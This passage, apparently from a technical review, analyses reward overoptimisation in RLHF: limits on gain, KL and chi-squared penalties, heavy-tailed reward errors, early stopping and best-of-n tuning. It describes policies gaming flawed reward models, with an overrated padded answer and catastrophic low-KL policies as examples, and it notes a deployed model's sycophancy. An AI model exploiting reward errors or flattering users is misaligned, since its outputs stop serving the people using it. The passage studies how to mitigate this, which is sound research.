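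σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The achievable gain therefore scales as √min(log M, K). If K is smaller, the developer could use the existing data to optimise further. If log M is smaller, a larger KL budget would not help, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to support more improvement.

The proof bounds the gain separately for each resource. For the KL budget, it uses the fact that the reference policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so the reward it receives is normally distributed. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much an average can rise when the distribution moves by K nats. Here it implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

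The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. Any gain must come from compared responses that are also candidate answers to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. No selection rule can beat always picking the best of them. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m), and allowing for the random number of candidates replaces m with 1 + 2pM. Both limits apply, so the smaller one is binding. The argument also holds for noisy labels, since noise cannot add information about responses that nobody compared.

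Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can nearly reach this limit. In their method, the developer picks about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and selects responses by the resulting ranking. With a large budget and many comparisons, the gain approaches a similar expression with √(2M) in place of 2M. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so when the data limit the gain, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √2.

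They conclude that K should grow with log(pM). Doubling the comparisons then justifies only about 0.69 more nats, and 500 times as many justify 6.2. For best-of-n, this still allows the number of candidates to grow in proportion to M, because the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1.

The theorem gives the rate at which the budget should grow but not a usable starting value, because nobody knows p for a real language model. It also does not predict the decline in gold reward past the peak. The proxy in the second half of the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the average gold reward, and the gain levels off when the data run out. Real reward models make worse errors, so a budget that is too large can lower the gold reward in practice, whereas in the theorem it only wastes optimisation.

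### The experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

In the accompanying experiment, Aouad and colleagues tested how the height of the peak depends on M. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192. They then fitted straight lines relating this peak to several functions of M, using ten proxies for each fit.

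The peak rises much more slowly than the number of comparisons, M. With noiseless labels and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, √M explained only 80.3% and M itself 57.1%.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log M had an R² of 0.990, which is not distinguishable from the 0.992 for √log M. The two functions have almost the same shape over the tested range, as √log M departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its total rise between M = 600 and M = 300,000. √log M did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The practical difference is modest in any case. Another hundredfold increase in comparisons would add 59% of the improvement seen across the tested range under √log M, and 74%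 under log M.

Noisy labels made the fits looser. Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The R² for √log M fell to 0.963 for the middle proxy and to 0.951 for the smallest, where log M fit slightly better (0.954). They suggest that noise has to average out over more comparisons before the predicted relation becomes clear.

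They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold scores, so they report what a developer would achieve with perfect knowledge of the peak. They chose it on the same 128 prompts that they used to measure the gain, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be a little too high. Because of this small winner's curse in the gold reward, measuring caution against the peak slightly overstates its cost. They also trained no policy, so the results do not cover the new kinds of output that reinforcement learning can produce. The fits concern the height of the peak and not its location, so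 the advice to increase the KL budget with log M still rests on the theorem.

### Choosing a margin without gold scores

A developer needs a safety margin only because the peak's location is uncertain, and the fitted formulas can be used to calculate how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer using best-of-n knows α but thinks the peak is equally likely to be at a distance of 2 or 4. The expected gold reward is highest at the harmonic mean of the two, 2.67, which is 11% below their ordinary average of 3. For reinforcement learning with possible peaks at 5 and 10, the same calculation gives 6.8 instead of 7.5. These margins are modest and add little expected reward. With α = 1, the best-of-n developer can expect a gold reward of 1.33 from stopping at 2.67 and 1.31 from stopping at 3. Assuming the more distant peak and stopping at 4 would give an expected reward of 1.00, compared with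 1.25 for stopping at 2.

The gold reward curve is nearly flat around its peak, so missing the peak by a small margin loses little reward, but the peak is also hard to locate. In the worked example, stopping 10% short of the peak distance leaves the gold reward only 0.0125 below its maximum. If gold rewards vary between outputs with a standard deviation of about one, a developer would need to score around 50,000 independent outputs at each setting to detect that difference reliably. Using the same prompts at both settings would reduce the number, but few developers could afford to collect human judgements on this scale.

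Large errors can arise when the reward model's behaviour changes. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n on 500 mathematics problems with 256 candidate answers each. When one reward model scored the question and answer together, the share of correct answers peaked at 64 candidates, though the fall after that was too small to distinguish from chance. When it scored the same answers without the questions, the share peaked at 4 candidates and had dropped by 6 percentage points by 256. The distance at the peak fell by more than half, from about 1.8 to 0.8.

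A curve that is still rising may fall at larger budgets. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n depends mainly on the outputs in roughly the top 1/n of proxy scores, so a fault confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until n approaches 1,000. In one of their simulations, the noise had tails only slightly thicker than those of a normal distribution. Theory guarantees that the gain eventually disappears in this case, but the curve was still rising at 512 candidates, the largest number they tested.

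There may also be more than one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Gui and colleagues prove only that the curve has no more turning points than the relation between proxy rank and true quality, and a small example supports this weaker version. Suppose outputs in the bottom 30% by proxy score are worth 0, the next 50% are worth 1, the next 19% are worth 0.2, and the top 1% are worth 1. The average true reward rises from 0.55 with one candidate to 0.64 with two, falls to 0.34 with 15, and rises again to 0.71 with 100. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the higher rewards that come later.

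Many curves have no visible peak. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Only one, on a programming task, had a statistically clear peak followed by a decline. Its correctness peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 32. For three other reward models on the same task, correctness was lower at every larger budget than with a single random draw, so the peak was at the reference policy and stopping there lost no correctness. If a curve is still rising at 32 candidates, the gold reward at that point can replace the unknown peak in the calculation, which makes the measured cost of stopping earlier a lower bound.

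## What a penalty on distance from the starting model costs

Developers who train with reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, based on the policy's distance from the starting model, and train until moving further no longer raises the penalised reward. They seldom pick a point on the gold-reward curve and stop there. The size of the penalty determines how far the policy moves, and therefore how much gold reward the developer gives up.

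### The penalised objective and its solution

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of proxy reward. Developers choose it, and it has nothing to do with the β in the fitted gold-reward curves.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. If r(y) is the proxy reward of output y, then

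π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*. No other policy at the same KL divergence has a higher proxy reward, so capping the divergence leads to the same set of policies as charging for it.

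Suppose a model can give an ordinary, an excellent or a padded answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the first two correctly but greatly overrates the padded one.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 94% | 84% | 12% |
| Excellent | 2 | 2 | 5% | 12% | 35% |
| Padded | 3 | −2 | 1% | 4% | 52% |

The reference policy's average gold reward is 0.08. With the weak penalty, β = 0.5, the model gives the padded answer more than half the time and the gold reward falls to −0.34. With β = 2, the padded answer stays rare and the gold reward is 0.16. The best result for any β is about 0.22, near β = 1, so the gold reward at β = 2 is about 0.06 lower than it could be.

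The strong penalty also limits the excellent answer, which the model gives only 12% of the time. To become as likely as the ordinary answer, it would need a proxy advantage of β · ln(0.94/0.05), which is 5.9 at β = 2 and 1.5 at β = 0.5. The formula uses only an answer's reference probability and its proxy reward, so a rare answer needs the same advantage whether its high score is right or wrong. If the reward model had scored the padded answer correctly, at −2, the gold reward would be 0.24 at β = 2 and 1.49 at β = 0.5. The strong penalty would then reduce gold reward by about 1.2 and prevent almost no harm.

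### Whether the penalty improves the curve

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty at several values of β, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with a stronger penalty levelled off at a shorter distance from the starting model but followed the same gold-reward curve as the others, so the penalty acted like early stopping. If this is true in general, a penalty sacrifices as much capability as stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance.

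At a given distance, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards, as expected from the exact solution, but no measurable increase in gold reward. The gap between proxy and gold reward was therefore wider with a penalty, and Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. PPO still limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent version, which indirectly slows movement away from the reference policy. They did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

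They also warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings). The team later said that some other settings had not produced the pattern, although it had recurred in other environments. They guessed that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach the same distance, and that something goes wrong in the extra steps. The equivalence with early stopping also cannot hold for every proxy, because if a proxy were almost identical to the gold model, a higher proxy reward at a given distance would also mean a higher gold reward.

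Some later experiments conflict with the original finding. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed β with two ways of loosening the penalty during training. One lowers the coefficient to β/i in stage i. The other keeps β constant but resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each stage. In theory both lead to the same policy, because each reset multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). In practice, the falling coefficient did notably better than the fixed one, and the resets did better still. Training for more steps between resets also improved the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The gold reward can therefore depend on how the policy moved away from the starting model as well as how far, and a fixed penalty may perform worse than an equally cautious alternative.

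*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests a bonus for varied outputs in place of the penalty on distance from the reference policy. In models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at similar divergences. Even a very tight limit on PPO's individual updates did not prevent this. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference when its coefficient was well tuned. Gao and colleagues obtained smooth curves with PPO's built-in restraint alone, but these runs suggest that developers cannot always rely on it.

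*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the more basic objection that a KL penalty does not correct errors in the reward. Training still maximises the same flawed score, but over a smaller set of policies. The paper recommends correcting the reward first. The three-answer example supports part of this objection, since no value of β raises the gold reward above 0.22, while correcting one score would allow it to approach 2.

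### Reward errors that defeat the penalty

A KL penalty protects against an overrated output only if making that output common increases the penalty by more than it increases the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely when the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

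Suppose the probability that an output of the reference policy has a proxy reward above x is 1/x². A new policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time, and otherwise samples from the reference policy's outputs that score above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the new policy instead samples outputs that score above 100,000, but only once in 10,000 responses, the average proxy reward rises by the same amount and the KL divergence is 0.0013 nats. Even with β = 100, the penalty is then only 0.13. Almost all the responses still come from the reference policy, so their average quality hardly changes.

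This trick works because extreme scores are not rare enough under the reference policy. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), a light tail, each of the same two policies would gain about 10 units of proxy reward at a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however extreme the scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy tail always allows policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the gold reward is light-tailed, the gold reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence shrinks towards zero. Raising β does not rule out these policies, but it holds back real improvements that need a larger divergence.

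Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under these assumptions, a developer who keeps lowering β eventually gets a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty would give. A KL penalty is therefore most useful against errors like the one in the padded answer, which is limited in size and concentrated on an output that the reference policy rarely gives.

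The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model as well. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would move a model 13.35 nats from the starting model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

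These tests found no evidence of the catastrophic case, but they covered only two models, and a light-tailed reward suggests that the errors are light-tailed but does not prove it. Kwa and colleagues' favourable result also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. The catastrophic policies are only some of the policies that score well, and training may not find them. A developer can rule them out by capping the proxy reward.

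### Penalising large changes in probability more heavily

KL divergence only weakly penalises outputs that become many times more likely, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is half the average of (ratio − 1)² under the reference policy. When an output with reference probability p becomes 50 times as likely, it contributes about 196p to the KL divergence and about 1,200p to the χ² divergence.

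If proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Adding the χ² term lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the padded answer becomes 52 times as likely under the KL penalty and 5 times as likely under the combined penalty. The gold reward is −0.34 under the KL penalty and 0.24 under the combined penalty. With the best β for each, the gold reward is about 0.22 under the KL penalty and 0.97 under the combined penalty, so the combined penalty's advantage is not just that it is stronger at the same β. At its best β, about 0.09, the combined penalty makes the excellent answer about 15 times as likely and the padded one about 25 times as likely. The excellent answer stays well ahead because it starts out five times as common as the padded one. The padded answer overtakes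 it only if β falls below about 0.024.

The drawback of the combined penalty is a smaller gain from good answers that the reference policy seldom gives. If the reward model had scored all three answers correctly, the gold reward at β = 0.5 would be 0.35 under the combined penalty and 1.49 under the KL penalty. Lowering β would recover the difference, but a developer cannot safely decide to do so without knowing that the scores are correct.

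Huang and colleagues state the trade-off as a theorem about χPO, their version of DPO, which replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. The theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy a developer might have wanted. Its main quantity is a coverage coefficient C, the ratio of the wanted policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, averaged over the wanted policy's outputs. If the wanted policy always gives the same answer, C is one divided by that answer's probability under the reference policy, so C is 20 for the excellent answer above.

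With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained policy's gold reward falls short of the other policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n). An answer with a reference probability of 0.1% therefore needs 50 times as many comparisons as one with 5% for the same guarantee. Part of the bound is β · C, the allowance for caution, which grows with the strength of the penalty and the rarity of the answer. For DPO and similar methods, the corresponding guarantees depend on the least well covered policy that training could produce, even if the developer only wants to match a well-covered one.

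The paper illustrates this with an example that uses n = 100 comparisons. One common answer has a reference probability of 50% and a gold reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of 0.5% each, one with a gold reward of 1 and the other with 0. All remaining answers have a gold reward of 0. In about 13% of cases, the comparisons include neither rare answer, and the reward model may then rank those two in the wrong order. If it does, a KL penalty with β of 0.11 or less gives the worthless rare answer at least as much probability as the common one, while a much larger β leaves too much probability on the remaining answers. Even with the best β, the policy's expected gold reward is about 0.08 lower than if it always gave the common answer. With the combined penalty and β = 0.1, the shortfall is only 0.03.

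The guarantee assumes bounded rewards, so it does not cover the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe. The best β depends on quantities that a developer cannot observe, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. They offer a default that does not depend on these quantities, but it loosens the bound from √(C/n) to C/√n, making it about 4.5 times as large for the excellent answer.

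### A penalty that fades during training

In DPO the penalty is implicit, and its strength can vary as the policy changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute this to training on a fixed set of responses from the reference policy. At first the DPO loss restrains the policy much as a KL penalty would. Later the policy produces many responses that are not in the data, and the loss does not restrain those. In a small example with four outputs and a low β, the implicit penalty could push the policy in the opposite direction to a true KL penalty.

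Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each training pair's loss by an importance weight. To compute the weight, they divide the current policy's probability for each response by the reference policy's, then multiply the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The weights let the fixed data stand in for fresh samples from the current policy. Because a few pairs could receive very large weights, the researchers cap them, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias.

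They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 3-billion-parameter policy and a gold model built from an 8-billion-parameter model. They used the gold model to label the training pairs and to measure the policy's win rate against the preferred summaries in the data. They trained for two passes through the data with three values of β and three random seeds.

With the weakest penalty, β = 0.01, standard DPO and most of the alternatives reached their highest win rate after 30–40% of the training data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level, and its distance from the reference policy settled at about 5.5. Among the earlier methods, only χPO also avoided the decline. With the strongest penalty, β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the others and achieved a higher win rate, so the standard methods had apparently left some improvement unused.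 IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at every value of β, and its win rate was about 92% with the best cap on the weights.

The method behaves like early stopping because, as training lowers the probability of the responses in the data, their weights shrink and the updates fade. The mechanism doesn't measure gold reward, so a developer still needs to check that the updates fade near the peak in gold reward and not well before or after it.

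Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on dialogue data with β = 0.05. IS-DPO won 84.6% of comparisons judged by a reward model and 74.0% of those judged by GPT-4, compared with 81.8% and 71.1% for DPO. χPO won 81.3% and 67.2%, so its stronger protection gave no advantage here. The choice of judge mattered more for a version of DPO that discourages long answers, which beat standard DPO by 2 percentage points according to the reward model but lost to it by 13 according to GPT-4.

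### Reading the cost from a sweep over β

Researchers usually estimate how much a penalty reduces capability by training with several values of β and comparing the results. The value of β alone does not show how conservative a run was, because doubling every proxy reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, and programs differ in how they apply the penalty.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares implementations of the penalty by how strongly each pulls an output's probability back towards its reference value. In the standard version, which PPO uses, the pull is the logarithm of the probability ratio, or 4.6 for an output that has become 100 times as likely. GRPO, which is popular for training reasoning models, usually uses an approximation whose pull on the same output is 0.99 and never exceeds 1. For an output that has become 100 times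 less likely, the approximation's pull is 99 instead of 4.6. The approximation is therefore weak against outputs that training has made much more common, including those a reward model overrates. Another version, which looks like a natural way to program the penalty, has no restraining effect on average.

To make a sweep interpretable, researchers therefore need to report the distance each run reached and how they calculated it. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) shows why the calculation matters. It proposes a method that holds the policy close to a mixture of the starting model and the current policy, and finds that this achieves more reward for less KL divergence than a fixed reference. But for the new method, it plots divergence from the mixture rather than from the starting model. Part of the advantage may come from this choice, since a policy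 can be close to the mixture but further from the starting model.

Experiments need to report gold reward at several training steps in each run. A strong penalty slows the policy's learning, so if all runs have the same number of steps, the one with the strongest penalty may end before the policy converges. Its low gold reward would then reflect too little training as well as the penalty. A run with a weak penalty may pass its peak gold reward long before the end, and comparing only final scores would then make the stronger penalty look better than it is. A run with no penalty (β = 0) shows whether the penalty achieves anything that stopping earlier would not.

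Repeating each setting with different seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots the reward model's score against KL divergence for two training algorithms under varying penalties, and attributes most of the differences between the two curves to noise. In the dialogue experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, the win rates judged by the reward model had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points across three seeds. If optimisation raises the win rate by 30 points at the peak, and the reinforcement learning formula holds for win rates, a penalty that keeps the policy at 80% of the peak distance leaves the win rate about 0.6 points below its peak. Three seeds would often be too few to distinguish that loss from zero.

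## What early stopping and smaller search budgets cost

In the experiments described so far, researchers found the peak by looking at gold scores afterwards. Developers who stop training early, or draw fewer candidates in best-of-n, usually have no such scores, so they need either a signal they can monitor during training or a small set of trusted judgements.

### Monitoring a training run

One way to decide when to stop optimising is to track the score from a second reward model. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored its outputs with both. A developer can stop when the second score levels off or falls while the first keeps rising, because the policy is then probably exploiting errors specific to the first model.

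This check leaves less data for training. If the peak gold reward is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, then training on 50,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 lowers the peak by about 3%. The check also misses errors that both models learned from the same annotators.

Metrics can stay good even when training goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model agreed with almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. Lambert notes that benchmark results had looked good and that users in A/B tests had preferred the new model. Expert testers thought it felt off, but no test measured sycophancy, so a stopping rule based on those metrics would not have stopped the training.

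Noisy measurements can also lead a developer to stop training too soon. Suppose gold reward follows the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4, and so peaks at 1.79 at a distance of 4.5. The developer scores 100 outputs at each checkpoint, and the scores have a standard deviation of one. Between distances of 1.5 and 2, gold reward rises by 0.19, but there is a 9% chance that the measured average falls. A developer who stops at the first fall and keeps the earlier checkpoint would then lose 30% of the peak gain. With 1,000 outputs per checkpoint, this mistake would almost never happen. Waiting for several falls in a row also makes it less likely, but lets training run further past a real peak.

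### Why the proxy and gold reward part

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs no gold scores during training. The developer instead supplies a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the gold reward.

Their theory covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, such as a grid that an agent crosses one cell at a time. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point called the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore defines a direction in this space, and expected reward rises at a constant rate as the occupancy measure moves in that direction.

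The angle between the proxy and gold directions measures how much the two rewards disagree, after we remove any part of them that no policy can affect. At zero degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically. At 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy direction does not change the gold reward.

A policy's frequencies cannot be negative and must be consistent with how the environment moves between states, so the possible policies fill a region with flat faces. Training that follows the steepest increase in proxy reward first moves straight in the proxy direction, which also raises the gold reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward fastest, and this may lower the gold reward.

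Each additional face turns the path further from the proxy direction, so the policy gains less proxy reward per unit of distance and gold reward becomes more likely to fall. In this account, the proxy is as accurate late in training as at the start, and the two rewards diverge because the policy can no longer improve both at once.

### A stopping rule based on the angle

Suppose a developer believes that the angle between the proxy and gold rewards is at most θ. Before each step, the developer divides the proxy reward the step would gain by the distance it would move the policy, and stops if this ratio is less than sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step below this threshold would reduce some gold reward within angle θ of the proxy, and that a step above it would reduce none.

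A two-dimensional example shows how the bound affects the stopping point. Let the proxy direction be straight up, with a length of one. The policy climbs one unit before it reaches the edge of the possible region. It then follows an edge that rises to the right at 50 degrees for one unit, and another that rises at 20 degrees for one unit. The proxy reward is highest at the end of this second edge. Over the three segments, the proxy reward increases by 1, 0.77 and 0.34 per unit of distance.

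If the gold direction leans θ degrees to the left of vertical, an edge that rises to the right at φ degrees changes the gold reward by sin(φ − θ) per unit of length, so the gold reward falls when φ is less than θ. A larger θ allows for gold directions that lean further left, so it rules out steeper edges and training stops sooner. The table gives the gold reward at each stopping point for three possible gold directions.

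| Assumed bound θ | Distance travelled | Gold leans 10° left | Gold leans 30° left | Gold leans 30° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 3 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 2.62 |
| 30° | 2 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

If the gold reward leans 10 degrees left, a bound of 60 degrees loses 45% of the available gain and a bound of 30 degrees loses 10%. If it leans 30 degrees left, a bound of 30 degrees stops training exactly at the peak, while a bound of 15 degrees, which is too small, lets training continue past it. Even a correct bound can lose a lot: if the gold reward leans 30 degrees right, the path happens to turn towards it, and stopping at a bound of 30 degrees loses 29% of the gain.

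The rule guarantees that gold reward never falls during training if the true angle is within the bound. If the ratio of proxy gain to distance also keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the training path with the highest worst-case gold reward. The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so implementations should follow the theorem.

### What the rule gave up in experiments

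Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in grids, a cliff-walking task, random environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the gold reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make the proxies. Gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case.

The stopping rule also gave up a lot of gold reward. The average loss was about 10% in random environments, 21% in trees, 30% in ordinary grids, 41% in grids with a penalty-free path to the goal, and 44% in the cliff task. The losses were very uneven. In random environments the median was about 0.1%, so the rule usually lost almost nothing and occasionally lost a great deal. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle between the proxy and the gold reward was small. The thresholds came from the actual angle, which a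 developer would not know, and a looser bound would have stopped training sooner.

The paper does not define the baseline for these percentages. Some losses are negative, as low as −62%, which would be impossible if the baseline were the peak gold reward. The baseline is probably the final gold reward after full optimisation of the proxy. If so, the averages understate the loss from caution, because the peak is higher than the final gold reward whenever gold reward declines.

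Among the cases with a decline, the rule lost less when the decline was larger. According to the fitted line, early stopping raised the final gold reward on average only when the decline exceeded about 21% of the reward's full range, but the line explains just 23% of the variation. In the four fifths of cases without a decline, stopping early could not raise the gold reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

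A language model has far too many states for anyone to list its occupancy measure. The paper suggests estimating it from sampled behaviour, though this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The experiments therefore show what can be lost by requiring a worst-case guarantee in small environments, and their percentages do not carry over to RLHF.

### Choosing the number of candidates

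In best-of-n, developers can compare budgets without running a new search for each one. Khalaf and colleagues use this shortcut in HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the n with the highest gold reward. HedgeTune requires a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores.

HedgeTune first replaces each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n gives a response of rank u a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so a weighted average of the gold scores estimates the gold reward for any n. The algorithm then solves for the n at which this average stops changing:

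∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the gold reward at rank u. The middle factor is negative below a rank of e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 12 the boundary is 0.92, so a slightly larger n shifts weight from the bottom 92% of responses to the top 8%. The search should stop when the shift no longer improves the average.

In the paper's toy example, the proxy reward x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gold reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), so it rises until x is about 0.92 and then falls to zero. The average gold reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.50 for best-of-4, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.43 for best-of-50 and 0.27 for best-of-100. HedgeTune finds the best sample count, about 12. A developer who fixed the budget at 4 samples would get a higher gold reward than one who chose 50, with less than a tenth of the compute.

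The equation also holds at a trough, beyond which more candidates help again. With trained reward models, Khalaf and colleagues saw some curves that fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. Plotting the estimated curve is safer than accepting the first solution.

### Soft best-of-n

A developer can also keep n large and choose less strictly. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(proxy reward / T). The temperature T controls the strength of the search. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one amounts to a single draw from the reference policy.

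*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows, this method approaches the optimal policy for training with a KL penalty whose coefficient is T. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats with this bound requires 14 candidates at T = 0.5, 132 at T = 0.25 and about 55,000 at T = 0.1. The guarantee concerns proxy reward, so it does not establish that soft selection improves the gold reward.

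*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the gap between best-of-n's gold reward and the highest possible one. Softening adds T · ln(1/p) to this limit, where T is the degree of softening and p is the reference policy's probability of giving one of the best responses. If p is 5%, that is 0.3 at T = 0.1. With softening, the limit depends on an average of the reward model's errors that gives large errors extra weight, rather than on its single worst error. If the reward model overrates 1% of responses by 1 and scores the rest correctly, the squared error in the limit is 1 for ordinary best-of-n, 0.54 at T = 0.1 and 0.03 at T = 0.5.

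If the reward model is perfect, softening therefore only makes the limit worse, but if the model is flawed, some intermediate temperature may be best. On a reward scale of 0 to 1, however, the limit in this example is above 1 at every temperature, so a developer cannot use it to choose a temperature.

Aminian and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter language model on prompts from a safety test, using another language model's judgements as the gold reward. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large n, and softening reduced the fall. They report the results only as graphs.

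Khalaf and colleagues measured the gain by generating 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversing the proxy's ranking among the top-scoring ones. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% with roughly 50 or more candidates.

That comparison holds n fixed, so it includes losses that a smaller n would also have avoided. In the toy example with unlimited candidates, soft best-of-n reaches 0.67 at the best temperature, while ordinary best-of-n falls towards zero. But ordinary best-of-n reaches 0.68 with 12 candidates. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests with trained reward models, soft best-of-n at the best temperature similarly matched the peak of ordinary best-of-n, and its gold reward then stayed nearly level as n grew. Softening protects a developer who has drawn too many candidates, but finding the right temperature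 requires the same gold scores as finding the right n.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random around a chosen average and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for the same proxy reward. The average is the only setting to tune, but tuning it also requires gold scores.

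### Fixed budgets and the cost of trusted labels

A fixed budget needs no gold scores, but the share of the peak gain it keeps depends on where the peak is. Best-of-16 keeps 98% in the toy example and 79% on the earlier worked curve, which peaks at about 1,400 candidates. With a poor reward model whose curve peaks at four candidates, the best-of-n formula implies that it keeps 51%. Calibrating the budget against gold scores could recover nearly half the peak gain in this last case, but almost none in the toy example.

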